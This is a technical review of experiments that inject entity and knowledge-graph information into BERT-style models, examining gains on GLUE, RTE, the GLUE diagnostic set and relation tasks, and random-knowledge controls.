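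Even "United States" often goes unlinked, so the raw counts overstate how often it refers to nothing. Broscheit assumed that mentions of the 1,000 most frequent entities always refer to something, and measured the average share p̄ of their mentions that had no link. For every phrase, he then subtracted p̄/(1 − p̄) unlinked mentions for each linked one. If p̄ were 0.6, he would subtract 1.5 for each linked mention, so a phrase with 400 linked and 600 unlinked mentions would have no unlinked ones left. The word "up", which is also a film title, might have 100 linked and 99,900 unlinked mentions, and would keep 99,750 of the unlinked ones.

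Updating all 700,000 rows at every training step would have exceeded the memory of his graphics cards. At each step, the program instead collected the correct entities for the current texts, then added the wrong entities to which the model gave the highest scores, up to 10,240 in all. That is about 1.5% of the table. The loss is the average, over all tokens and these sampled entities, of

−[yᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ + (1 − yᵢⱼ) log(1 − pᵢⱼ)]

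where yᵢⱼ is the label, between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives the film a probability of 0.9 and the label is 1. The cost is 0.11. If it also gives the Norse god 0.9 where the label is 0, that costs 2.30. A random sample would consist mostly of entities that the model already rejects, such as villages and footballers, and would teach it little about telling one Thor from another.

Training took four passes through 8.8 million Wikipedia fragments of 110 tokens each, at five days per pass on two graphics cards. BERT's own weights stayed frozen for the first one and a half passes, and only the table changed.

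### What the training added

AIDA is a collection of news articles in which people marked the entities by hand. Broscheit fine-tuned each version on AIDA's 946 training articles and scored it on 231 test articles using strict F1, which counts an entity as found only if every token of its name has the right label.

| Model | F1 on AIDA test |
|---|---|
| Plain BERT, table trained only on AIDA | 49.6 |
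| BERT frozen, table trained on Wikipedia | 64.7 |
| BERT and table both trained on Wikipedia | 74.8 |
| The same with 500,000 entities, longer fragments and 14 passes | 79.3 |

The best specialised system at the time scored 82.4.

He reads the step from 49.6 to 64.7 as a measure of the entity knowledge BERT already had. The table can pick out an entity only if BERT's vectors already distinguish it from others, and those vectors did not change during the Wikipedia stage. Some of the 15 points must come from coverage, though, because a table trained only on AIDA cannot predict an entity that the 946 articles never mention. The next 10 points reflect what BERT learned, although the table had also trained for two and a half more passes by then. In the longer training run, validation scores jumped as soon as BERT's weights were free to change, which supports his reading.

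This model did learn about entities, but what it learned is fairly narrow. A link identifies which Thor a sentence is about, but not who directed the film or when it came out, and BERT's pretraining had already included the text of Wikipedia. If Broscheit is right about its errors, the model was also weakest on rare entities, which are where plain BERT has most to learn. In 57 of the 100 errors he sampled, it made no prediction where there was an entity to find, which he attributes mostly to entities with few training examples.

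### A control of equal size

For GLUE and the question-answering tests, Broscheit ran two encoders on each input and gave the classifier both outputs. One pair combined plain BERT with the entity-trained BERT, and the other combined two plain BERTs, so both pairs had about 220 million parameters. For translation, he compared a single plain BERT with a single entity-trained BERT, each connected to a network that generated the German text.

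SQuAD 2 consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and some passages do not contain the answer. SWAG tests whether a model can pick the sentence that most plausibly continues a scene. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one.

| Task | Two plain BERTs | Plain and entity-trained BERT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 59.92 | 59.97 | +0.05 |
| SST-2 | 92.73 | 92.43 | −0.30 |
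| MRPC | 89.16 | 90.13 | +0.97 |
| STS-B | 89.90 | 89.60 | −0.30 |
| QQP | 91.64 | 91.21 | −0.43 |
| MNLI | 84.96 | 84.78 | −0.18 |
| QNLI | 91.21 | 91.15 | −0.06 |
| RTE | 71.48 | 73.64 | +2.16 |
| WNLI | 56.33 | 56.33 | 0.00 |
| SQuAD 2 | 76.89 / 73.83 | 76.36 / 73.46 | −0.53 / −0.37 |
| SWAG | 80.70 | 80.76 | +0.06 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 22.51 | 22.20 | −0.31 |

The paper labels the two SQuAD scores "matched/mismatched", which are MNLI's categories. They are presumably F1 and exact match, the usual SQuAD metrics.

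Excluding WNLI, where both pairs do little better than chance, the average GLUE gain is 0.24 points. All of that gain comes from RTE, and the other seven tasks average a loss of 0.04. The SQuAD score also fell slightly, which is perhaps the most surprising result because SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia articles, the source of the entity training.

The control, a pair of plain BERTs, matches the entity-trained pair in size but not in training. The entity-trained BERT had an extra two and a half passes over Wikipedia fragments, and the second plain BERT had none. The two plain BERTs also start from identical weights, so the second adds little that the first lacks, while almost any differently trained partner would add some variety. Both differences favour the entity-trained pair, so they make the results that show no gain more convincing and the gain on RTE less convincing. A fairer control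 would replace the second plain BERT with one trained for as long on the same fragments by ordinary masked-word prediction, like the control in KEPLER's experiments.

The two RTE scores are consistent with 198 and 204 correct answers on the 277-item development set, a rise of six. If the two pairs disagreed on 30 items, a split of 18 to 12 or better would occur by chance about 18% of the time, before counting any variation between seeds. The RTE rise is also the largest among twelve benchmarks, and one of twelve is likely to look good by chance alone. Broscheit does not give the number of runs behind each score, though he reports that the version with 500,000 entities led to the same outcomes.

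### Three explanations and how to separate them

Broscheit offers three possible reasons for the flat results and leaves them to later research:

- The training and test items share entities, so a model without entity knowledge can pick up what it needs from the training examples.
- Entities are too scarce in the training data to make a difference.
- The tasks do not need entity knowledge, because other cues in the text are enough.

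The simplest experiment would replace every name in the data with a neutral placeholder, such as "Person A", using the same placeholder wherever the name recurs. If plain BERT scored as well as before, the third explanation would be right. Wang and colleagues hid names this way when they tested KEPLER on relations between entities, but they did not do so on GLUE.

If the score fell, the names would matter, and researchers could test the first explanation by splitting the data again so that no entity in the test set appears in the training set. If that explanation is right, plain BERT's score should drop more than the entity-trained model's. To test the second explanation, they could keep the number of training examples constant and raise the share that mention an entity. If the scarcity of such examples is the obstacle, the entity-trained model's lead should grow with that share.

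The RTE result, if real, counts against the second explanation. RTE has the fewest training examples of the eight usual GLUE tasks, so fine-tuning on it gives a model few chances to learn how to use entity information. If the second explanation were right, RTE should have gained least. The first explanation fits better, because 2,500 training examples can cover only some of the entities in the test items. That leaves more room for improvement from a model that already recognises the entities.

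### RTE across the studies

The table shows how scores on GLUE's four small tasks changed for the models that use entities or graphs. The column headings give the number of training examples. The last two rows come from the eight-model study by Xu and colleagues.

| Comparison | RTE (2,500) | RTE in answers | MRPC (3,700) | STS-B (7,000) | CoLA (8,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ERNIE and BERT-base | +2.4 | +72 of 3,000 | −0.7 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
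| BERT_CS-base and BERT-base | +3.1 | +93 of 3,000 | −3.0 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| BERT_CS-large and BERT-large | +0.6 | +18 of 3,000 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| KEPLER and its control, published | +2.9 | +8 of 277 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| KEPLER and its control, draft | −7.2 | −20 of 277 | +1.1 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| CoLAKE and RoBERTa | −0.8 | −2 of 277 | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Entity-trained pair and plain pair | +2.2 | +6 of 277 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
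| KT-Attn, mean of eight models | +1.0 | +3 of 277 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| All four methods, mean of eight models | −0.3 | −1 of 277 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

Outside the table, the two dictionary models DictBERT and Dict-BERT gained 7.0 and 4.2 points on RTE, and KAM-BERT gained nothing.

RTE scores rise more often than they fall. Without KEPLER's draft and the last row, the average change is +1.6 points on RTE, −0.2 on MRPC, −0.4 on STS-B and +0.4 on CoLA. But adding the draft back lowers the RTE average to +0.5, so how strong the pattern looks depends on a single comparison.

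Most of the individual gains are about as large as the differences between random seeds. Yu, Xiao and colleagues found that plain RoBERTa-base varied by 1.6 points on RTE from seed to seed. If that is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, close to the gains of Tsinghua ERNIE and the entity-trained pair. KEPLER's published lead is harder to attribute to seeds because it compares medians of five runs. In KEPLER's draft, which used a different recipe, the model trailed by more than twice that margin.

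Tsinghua ERNIE's 72 extra correct answers look more impressive because they come from 3,000 test items. If the two models disagreed on 450 of them, chance in the choice of items would typically produce a lead of about 21. But a larger test set does not reduce the variation between random seeds, and Zhang and colleagues compared a single submission of each model. BERT_CS-base's gain has the same problem. The two gains are also not independent, because both are measured from the same leaderboard score for BERT-base, 66.4. Bai and colleagues' own fine-tuned BERT-base, the baseline for KAM-BERT, scored 67.9 on the same test set. Against that baseline, Tsinghua ERNIE gains 0.9 points and BERT_CS-base 1.6.

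Xu and colleagues provide the best check on whether RTE scores tend to rise, because they reported every combination of model and method. RTE rose in 16 of their 32 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in three, with changes ranging from −5.4 to +2.9 points. BERT-large with KT-Attn rose from 198 correct answers to 204, the same change as in Broscheit's table.

A task this noisy will often show the largest gain or the largest loss in a results table. Researchers tend to describe gains and losses differently. In the KEPLER draft, Wang and colleagues called the model's results on small datasets like RTE unstable. The dictionary and eight-model studies, where RTE scores rose, list it among the tasks that benefit from knowledge.

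### Does knowledge help when training data are scarce?

The idea behind this explanation is reasonable, because a model trained on 393,000 examples can learn from the task itself much of what outside knowledge would have supplied, while one trained on 2,500 depends more on what it learned beforehand. Broscheit points out that RTE has only 0.5–2% as much training data as GLUE's two larger inference tasks, and Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that knowledge helps a model make full use of a small training set.

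Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes from two tests of whether a model can identify how two entities in a sentence are related. Tsinghua ERNIE beat BERT by 3.4 points of F1 on FewRel, which has 8,000 training examples in their version, and by 2.0 points on TACRED, which has 68,000. Besides being smaller, FewRel has sentences that express facts from Wikidata, the source of the model's entity vectors, while almost 80% of TACRED's examples express no relation. Zhang and colleagues removed the facts in FewRel from the graph before training, but the entities still had vectors.

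A better comparison changes only the number of examples. In the few-shot version of FewRel, the model sees one or five labelled sentences for each of several new relations and must sort further sentences among them. Wang and colleagues tested KEPLER against its control in this way. One method, Proto, assigns a sentence to the relation whose examples have the most similar vectors. The other, PAIR, puts a new sentence and an example into one input and judges whether they express the same relation. These are the accuracies with ten relations to choose from:

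| Method | Examples per relation | Control | KEPLER | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proto | 1 | 76.43 | 81.10 | 4.7 | 20% |
| Proto | 5 | 91.74 | 92.67 | 0.9 | 11% |
| PAIR | 1 | 83.32 | 85.48 | 2.2 | 13% |
| PAIR | 5 | 89.02 | 90.51 | 1.5 | 14% |

With Proto, the graph training helps far more with one example than with five, even after accounting for the fewer errors that remain with five. With PAIR, it removes about the same share of errors in both cases. The idea therefore has some support on a test about entities, but that support depends on the method.

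GLUE offers less support. MRPC, STS-B and CoLA show no consistent gain, although each has under 3% of MNLI's training data, so scarce training data alone is not enough to produce one. MRPC is the closest comparison to RTE, with 3,700 pairs of news sentences that are also full of names, and its average change is slightly negative. RTE scores also rise strongly with methods that add no outside facts, such as training on MNLI first or BERT-TNF's reuse of the contexts of rare words. With so few examples, a model benefits from almost any useful preparation, so a gain on RTE alone cannot show that the added facts helped.

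Researchers could test this on MNLI by fine-tuning a knowledge-enriched model and its control on random subsets, from 2,500 examples up to all 393,000, with several seeds for each size. If knowledge makes up for missing examples, the enriched model's lead should widen as the subsets shrink. The development set has about 9,800 items, so a two-point lead would be nearly 200 answers instead of six.

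## Entailment examples that need outside facts

An added fact can help only on items that depend on it, so a large gain on a few such items barely changes the score on the whole test. Some researchers have therefore scored models separately on items that need the added knowledge, and found much larger gains.

### KIM and single-word substitutions

The clearest contrast comes from KIM (Knowledge-based Inference Model), which is older than BERT. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), a different team from DictBERT's, built it in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* by adding WordNet to ESIM, a strong entailment model of the time that had pretrained word vectors but no pretrained encoder.

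ESIM compares every word of the premise (the text a reader takes as true) with every word of the hypothesis (the claim to judge). For each pair of words, KIM also gets five numbers from WordNet:

- 1 if the words are synonyms;
- 1 if they are antonyms;
- 1 − n/8 if the second word is a more general term n steps above the first, so (dog, canid) gets 0.875;
- the same value if the second word is the more specific one;
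- 1 if they are different words under the same general term, such as "dog" and "wolf".

The five numbers form a vector r, which KIM uses in three places. It raises the score that decides which words to align:

e = a · b + λ · 1(r)

Here a and b are the vectors of the two words, and 1(r) is 1 if any of the five numbers is nonzero. KIM then uses r when it compares each word with its counterpart and when it sets each word's weight in the vector for the whole sentence.

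In one SNLI example, the premise describes a person standing in a wheat field and the hypothesis describes a person standing in a corn field. ESIM incorrectly predicted entailment. KIM also received a WordNet feature indicating that wheat and corn are both kinds of cereal, and it correctly predicted contradiction.

KIM scored 88.6% on the full SNLI test set and ESIM scored 87.9%. Chen and colleagues then ran both models on 8,193 items that Max Glockner and others published in 2018. Each item tests one word substitution in a simple sentence. ESIM's score fell to 65.6% and KIM's to 83.5%, a difference of nearly 1,500 correct answers. If KIM's gain on SNLI came only from items like these, they would make up about 4% of the SNLI test set (0.7 ÷ 17.9).

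| Replaced word | Items | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 613 | 25.4 | 70.8 |
| Nationalities | 755 | 35.9 | 73.5 |
| Ordinals (first, second) | 663 | 21.0 | 56.6 |
| Drinks | 731 | 63.7 | 96.6 |
| Cardinals (one, two) | 759 | 75.5 | 93.4 |
| Antonyms | 1,147 | 70.4 | 86.5 |
| Planets | 60 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Synonyms | 894 | 99.7 | 92.1 |

Countries, nationalities, drinks and ordinals account for about 70% of the improvement. WordNet groups words of each kind under one general term, so the test matches the added knowledge very closely.

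The test's labels are also unbalanced. Apart from the synonyms, almost every category replaces a word with one that excludes it, so "contradiction" is the right answer to nearly nine items in ten. A model that always gave that answer would probably score higher than KIM. KIM's drop in accuracy on synonyms suggests that the WordNet features bias it somewhat towards "contradiction". That bias cannot fully explain KIM's gains, because KIM also improved on SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common.

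The experiments with less training data are better evidence that the relations themselves matter. With 0.8% of SNLI's training set, about 4,000 examples, WordNet raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.6%. With the full training set, it raised accuracy by 0.6 points over Chen and colleagues' own ESIM run. They also randomly deleted some of the WordNet relations, and accuracy rose with the share they kept, most clearly when training data were scarce. These experiments come close to testing whether knowledge makes up for missing examples on MNLI. But ESIM had to learn nearly everything about how words relate from those 4,000 examples, while BERT has learned much of it from billions of words of text.

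### ConceptNet turned into sentences

Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, asked whether BERT also shows a flat average with large gains on a few items. Their knowledge sources were ConceptNet and Open Mind Common Sense, the collection of plain English statements from which much of ConceptNet derives.

BERT learns from text, so they first turned the graph into text by random walks. A program starts at a random concept, follows a random link to a neighbour, writes that link as a sentence, and repeats with the neighbour as the subject of the next sentence. A walk from alcoholism to stigma to Christianity to religion begins with "alcoholism causes stigma" and ends with the statement that Christianity is part of religion. About 2.3 million walks produced 34.6 million sentences.

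They trained on these sentences with BERT's ordinary masked-word objective, but changed only the weights of adapters. In symbols, an adapter computes

Adapter(X) = X + f(XW_d + b_d)W_u + b_u

X holds the token vectors, W_d shrinks each from 768 numbers to 64, f is the non-linear function, W_u expands the result back to 768, and b_d and b_u are learned constants. Because X is added to the result, an adapter with weights near zero leaves BERT nearly unchanged. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has two adapters, one after self-attention and one after the layer's second step, which processes each token separately. The 24 adapters add about 2.4 million weights, 2% of the model.

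The next table gives test scores for two stages of training on each source. Lauscher and colleagues' average includes GLUE's separate diagnostic set, so the table also gives the mean of the other nine scores.

| Model | Reported average | Mean without diagnostic set | Diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 75.1 | 79.6 | 34.2 |
| Open Mind, 25,000 steps | 75.0 | 79.4 | 35.7 |
| Open Mind, 100,000 steps | 75.3 | 79.8 | 34.8 |
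| ConceptNet, 50,000 steps | 75.5 | 79.8 | 37.0 |
| ConceptNet, 100,000 steps | 74.6 | 78.7 | 37.8 |

No model changes the average by a full point. For comparison, *GRADIEND* (2025), a paper on bias in language models, reports margins of error between 1.0 and 2.0 points for its GLUE averages. The model with the worst average has the best diagnostic score, so anyone choosing by the average would have rejected it.

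### Inside GLUE's diagnostic set

A model answers the diagnostic items with the classifier it learned on MNLI. Wang and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and made small edits to each, creating pairs whose two sentences share most of their words. They labelled every pair in both directions and tagged it with what a reader needs to solve it. The 284 knowledge items are divided into world knowledge and common sense. The 368 items on word meaning are divided into seven groups, including one for named entities, where the answer depends on what a name stands for.

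Scores use a three-label version of the Matthews correlation, multiplied by 100 here. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of 100 items, so BERT's 34.2 leaves plenty of room to improve. Lauscher and colleagues report the following breakdown:

| Model | Word meaning | Knowledge | World knowledge | Common sense | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 38.5 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 29.0 | 15.1 |
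| Open Mind, 25,000 steps | 39.1 | 27.1 | 25.3 | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| Open Mind, 100,000 steps | 37.5 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| ConceptNet, 50,000 steps | 40.2 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 25.6 | 26.0 |
| ConceptNet, 100,000 steps | 44.2 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 24.4 | 36.5 |

All four adapter models improve on world knowledge and named entities but get worse on common sense. Averaging hides this difference, as the last row shows. The ConceptNet model gains 15.3 points on world knowledge but only 5.0 on all knowledge items, because it does worse on the common-sense half. It gains 3.6 points on the whole diagnostic set but loses 0.7 and 0.2 points on the standard MNLI test sets with the same classifier.

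Wang and colleagues chose the examples by hand, so they advise comparing models within a category rather than categories with one another. BERT's lower score on world knowledge (10.3) than on common sense (29.0) is therefore not evidence that it is worse at facts than at common sense.

### How many answers the gains represent

A correlation makes a small number of answers look large. If a model gives each label about as often as it is correct, the score is

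R = (accuracy − q) / (1 − q)

where q is the accuracy that random guessing with the same mix of labels would reach. Among the knowledge items, 42% are entailments, 32% contradictions and 26% neutral, so q = 0.42² + 0.32² + 0.26², or about 0.35. BERT's 20.2 then corresponds to an accuracy of 48%, and the best adapter model's 27.1 to 52%. That difference is about 13 of the 284 items.

Wang and colleagues do not give the sizes of the finer categories. If world knowledge and common sense each account for half of the knowledge items, each has about 142, and the largest gain on world knowledge, 15.3 points, is about 14 more correct answers. The 368 items on word meaning fall into seven groups of about 53 on average, so the 21.4-point gain on named entities may be as few as seven answers. Some groups are even smaller. Laverghetta, Nighojkar and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Psychometric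 Properties Using Computational Language Models*, kept only diagnostic items with a single tag, which left 811 items in 20 categories, the smallest with 15.

How likely a 14-answer lead is to arise by chance depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right, which Lauscher and colleagues do not report. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (2025) includes a constructed case in which two classifiers both score 0.40, yet exactly one of them is right on 120 of 300 items. Suppose exactly one of BERT and the adapter model is right on 40 of the 142 world-knowledge items, and they split those 27 to 13. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 2% of the time. For a split of 11 to 4 on named entities, the figure would be about 6%.

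These figures are too favourable for two reasons. The items come in pairs with the same sentences in reverse order, so one missing fact can decide two answers. The calculation also ignores variation between training runs. All four adapter models are compared with one BERT baseline, whose nine GLUE test scores are identical to those published in the BERT_CS comparison, so it is probably a single older submission. If that run happened to be weak on world knowledge, all four models would appear to gain.

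The pattern is still more convincing than the rises on RTE across studies. Lauscher and colleagues expected gains on items that match the knowledge source, and world-knowledge scores improved with both sources. They did not expect common-sense scores to fall, but the drop is at most 4.6 points, or about four answers.

### Stockholm, Sweden and what the adapters learned

One diagnostic premise is "The sides came to an agreement after their meeting in Stockholm." The hypothesis replaces "Stockholm" with "Sweden." ConceptNet lists Stockholm as part of Sweden, so a meeting in Stockholm is also a meeting in Sweden, and the hypothesis follows. The reverse does not follow, since the sides could have met in Malmö. A model that has learned only that the two names are related would get the reversed item wrong.

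Lauscher and colleagues give the Stockholm fact as an example of knowledge that ConceptNet contains and the test needs, but it may not explain their result. Wold (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Masked Language Modeling and Adapters for Factual Knowledge Injection*, reused their method and reports that their ConceptNet text contained only four relations: antonym, synonym, "is a" and "manner of". If so, the adapters never trained on the sentence about Stockholm. However, Lauscher and colleagues' own illustration of a walk includes "part of", which conflicts with Wold's account.

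Two of their other examples, that a roadster is a car and that "indigenous" is a synonym of "aboriginal", would still hold because both relations are among Wold's four. If he is right, the adapters learned mostly about word meanings, which would fit the gain on word meaning from 38.5 to 44.2. The improvement on "world knowledge" would then be more like KIM's improvement on drinks and countries than like learning facts about the world.

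Wold also tested whether the adapters had stored facts, using LAMA, which hides one word of a factual statement and records how highly the model ranks the right one. On 29,774 statements from ConceptNet covering 16 relations, the adapters made both BERT and RoBERTa worse. "Is a" was the only relation in both the training text and the test. The adapter models did better on it, although the concepts overlapped by just 5.7%, so they may have learned what kind of word follows "is a" more than particular facts.

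When Wold retrained the adapters on the 16 relations in the test, BERT improved by up to 6.4%, mainly because the right word appeared more often somewhere among its many guesses. BERT's first guess was right about as often as before. An entailment example usually needs one specific fact, so this kind of knowledge is of limited help.

### Two meanings of "common sense"

The lower common-sense scores mostly reflect how the labels are defined rather than a failure of the method. Wang and colleagues define world knowledge as what people can clearly state as facts, and common sense as knowledge that is "more difficult to express as facts" and that most people share. Every entry in ConceptNet is a triple, so although it is known as a store of common sense, nearly all of it is world knowledge by this definition. Lauscher and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they read the test items.

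In one of the common-sense items, the premise "My jokes fully reveal my character" entails the hypothesis "If everyone believed my jokes, they'd know exactly who I was." To see this, a reader has to work out that the jokes inform only people who take them at face value, that character is a large part of who someone is, and that "who I was" refers to identity, not a name. ConceptNet may connect character with personality and personality with identity, but it has no entry for this use of "who I was", and no triple specifies how to combine these steps.

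Other common-sense items look easier to capture in a graph. In one, the model must conclude that someone who sees his barber every week gets his hair cut every week. A graph could include the fact that barbers cut hair, but the model must still infer that "seeing" a barber means getting a haircut rather than meeting him socially.

Test designers categorize the same knowledge differently. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), in *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena*, found no agreed set of categories or names. A scheme from 2010 puts geographical knowledge under word meaning, so the Stockholm item would count as a vocabulary question there. CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, has a category for common sense but none for world knowledge. A claim that a knowledge graph improves "common sense" is therefore hard to interpret without reading the test items.

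Knowing a relevant fact does not always settle the answer. Laverghetta and colleagues discuss a premise that a train on BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, is late, and a hypothesis that the speaker will miss a tour of the Statue of Liberty. Someone who knows that the statue is in New York might label the pair a contradiction. But the speaker could be taking the train to the airport, which would make the pair neutral.

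### ConceptNet relations in a prompt

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on six small text-generating models from the Gemma, Llama and Phi families. The models get no extra training. A program finds the nouns, verbs and modifiers in both sentences and searches ConceptNet for relations between them. It sorts the results into four groups:

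- the hypothesis word is more general than the premise word, or equivalent to it;
- the two words are opposites or alternatives, like "dog" and "cat";
- the hypothesis word is more specific;
- ConceptNet connects the hypothesis word to nothing in the premise.

The program can also chain relations, such as from Stockholm to Sweden to Europe. The model answers the question four times, each time with one group in its prompt, and a decision tree trained on labelled examples combines the four answers into one. On SNLI, accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Llama 3.1 but only 0.4 for Phi-3 medium. On RTE, four of the six models changed by less than a point.

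Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez also ran the models on SuperGLUE's version of the diagnostic set, which has the same kind of items but only two labels. Of its 1,104 items, 58.3% are not entailments, so a model that always answered "not entailment" would score 58.3%.

| What the model receives | Llama 3.2 | Phi-3 medium |
|---|---|---|
| The two sentences only | 59.98 | 76.81 |
| Plus direct ConceptNet relations | 59.78 | 77.26 |
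| Plus all the sorted relations at once | 61.50 | 77.35 |
| Full method with the decision tree | 63.49 | 77.89 |

Adding plain ConceptNet relations made almost no difference, with Llama getting about two fewer answers right and Phi five more. The full method gained Llama about 39 correct answers and Phi about 12. For Llama, it corrected about 116 wrong answers and spoiled about 76 right ones, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. For Phi, it corrected about 37 and spoiled about 25, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in twelve.

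Much of the benefit may come from the decision tree rather than ConceptNet. The tree learns from labelled examples, which the baseline never sees. For Llama, the F1 score on non-entailments rose from 54.3 to 64.1, while the F1 score on entailments fell slightly. So the tree mostly corrected a tendency to answer "entailment" too often, which it could do without any outside facts. When a simple majority vote replaced the tree on another dataset, results were about the same as the baseline's or worse.

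These scores cover the whole diagnostic set, where most items test grammar, logic or word meaning, so they provide little evidence about performance on the 284 knowledge items. A comparison on those items alone, with the same tree applied to four prompts without relations, would separate the effect of ConceptNet from the effect of the labelled examples.

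## Replacing the knowledge with random or false knowledge

If a model improves because of the injected facts, replacing them with wrong ones should remove the improvement. When a model scores just as well with a random entity's vector in place of the right one, the gain must come from something else in the method, such as extra training, extra parameters or a hint about which words are names. Researchers have run this control with knowledge about unrelated entities, numerical noise and systematically false statements. Models mostly score about the same with these replacements as with the correct knowledge. The clearest exceptions are on tests built from the same database as the knowledge.

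### Random entities and noise

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, reran five published models, changing only the knowledge input. In the aligned condition, a model gets knowledge about the entities in its text, as its designers intended. In the random condition, it gets an item drawn at random from the same source, in the same format. In the noise condition, it gets random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Each condition applied during both fine-tuning and testing and was run with five random seeds.

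Three of the models are Tsinghua ERNIE, KnowBert and K-BERT. LUKE extends RoBERTa with vectors for Wikipedia entities, which it processes alongside the words. KeBioLM adds vectors from the medical database UMLS to a biomedical encoder. The table shows selected results with standard deviations. The Open Entity task is to identify the type of a marked name or phrase. HowNet is a Chinese vocabulary database.

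| Model and test | Plain model | Aligned | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 ± 0.41 | 75.37 ± 0.31 | 75.07 ± 0.06 |
| Tsinghua ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 ± 3.60 | 63.73 ± 3.64 | – |
| LUKE, SQuAD 1.1 | 90.9 | 92.34 ± 0.09 | 92.39 ± 0.11 | 92.33 ± 0.04 |
| KnowBert, WiC | – | 69.53 ± 1.24 | 69.25 ± 1.09 | – |
| K-BERT, medical names, medical graph | 92.5 | 94.00 ± 0.18 | 93.89 ± 0.33 | 93.79 ± 0.32 |
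| K-BERT, financial names, HowNet | 86.1 | 87.49 ± 0.08 | 87.35 ± 0.19 | 87.15 ± 0.11 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 ± 1.05 | 88.57 ± 0.92 | – |
| KeBioLM, gene names | 83.8 | 83.99 ± 0.22 | 83.25 ± 0.61 | – |

The main tables contain 14 pairs of scores for aligned and random knowledge. Aligned knowledge scores higher in six pairs, lower in seven and the same in one, and its average lead is 0.01 points.

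Fu and colleagues also took a fine-tuned Tsinghua ERNIE and swapped in random entities only at test time. The vector of the start marker, which the classifier takes as input, generally had a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the original. On TACRED, the model gave the same answer in more than 99.6% of cases. It had apparently learned to make almost no use of the entity vectors.

Even when two five-run averages tie, a small effect is possible, and its maximum size depends on the test. On Open Entity, results vary little enough between seeds to rule out an advantage for aligned knowledge of more than about 0.5 points, while the model's lead over BERT is 1.8 points. On WiC, an advantage of up to about 2 points would still fit the data. KnowBert's published lead over the better BERT-large score on WiC is 1.4 points, so this experiment cannot show whether the right WordNet entries produced it.

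### Does wrong knowledge regularise?

Models given random vectors or noise still appear to beat the plain models. Fu and colleagues suggest that injection works like data augmentation, which slightly alters training examples so that a model cannot memorise them exactly. On Open Entity, they measured the gap between training loss and validation loss, which widens when a model memorises its training data. Aligned knowledge, random knowledge and noise all narrowed the gap. Fu and colleagues present data augmentation as one of many possible explanations.

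A simpler explanation for most of the models is that the gain came from their earlier pretraining. Tsinghua ERNIE, KnowBert, LUKE and KeBioLM all learned from correctly linked entities during pretraining, and all three conditions start from those weights, so a gain from pretraining would survive any later replacement. Fine-tuning Tsinghua ERNIE without entity vectors, and plain BERT with noise, could separate the two explanations. The noise explanation is most plausible for K-BERT, which adds its triples to an ordinary BERT.

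But K-BERT's lead, like every lead over a plain model in the table, depends on a baseline copied from an earlier paper. LUKE's baseline is the least suitable, because LUKE builds on RoBERTa but the table compares it with BERT-large. When the researchers did rerun a model, the result could differ a lot. Tsinghua ERNIE's published TACRED score is 67.97, two points above BERT's, but it scored 63.79 in the rerun, two points below. The researchers attribute the difference to flaws in the dataset. The comparison of aligned with random knowledge avoids this problem because the same code produced both scores.

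In the noise tables for LUKE and Tsinghua ERNIE, the rows labelled "random" mistakenly repeat the aligned scores from the earlier tables, including the standard deviations. This makes little difference, because the noise scores are within 0.3 points of both the aligned and the random scores.

These results provide little evidence about GLUE and SuperGLUE. WiC is the only task from either collection, and its scores have a standard deviation of more than a point between seeds. The other tests cover names, entity types, relations or Wikipedia passages. Knowledge should help most on those tests, though, so a tie there gives little reason to expect it to help more on a sentiment test.

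### Short concept triples

Fu and colleagues argue that models fail to use the knowledge because there is too much of it and it is too varied. They appended Wikidata triples to the input as text, and the advantage of aligned over random triples generally shrank as they added more triples per name.

Their remedy is one short triple per entity, consisting of its title, its type in Wikidata and a broader concept from WordNet. After a sentence about the death of the internet's most famous cat, the program appends "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)". WordNet has about 117,000 concepts, while Wikidata has over 80 million entities, so the model sees the same few labels again and again. They tested this with BERT-base:

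| Test | Plain BERT, copied | Random concept triples | Aligned concept triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.09 ± 0.53 | 75.47 ± 0.44 |
| FewRel | 84.89 | 83.43 ± 0.62 | 87.34 ± 0.06 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 61.04 ± 8.84 | 66.54 ± 1.36 |

The two conditions differ clearly only on FewRel, by 3.9 points. The Open Entity gap of 0.4 is about as large as the variation between seeds. The TACRED gap is wider, but a standard deviation of 8.84 suggests that at least one of the random runs went badly wrong.

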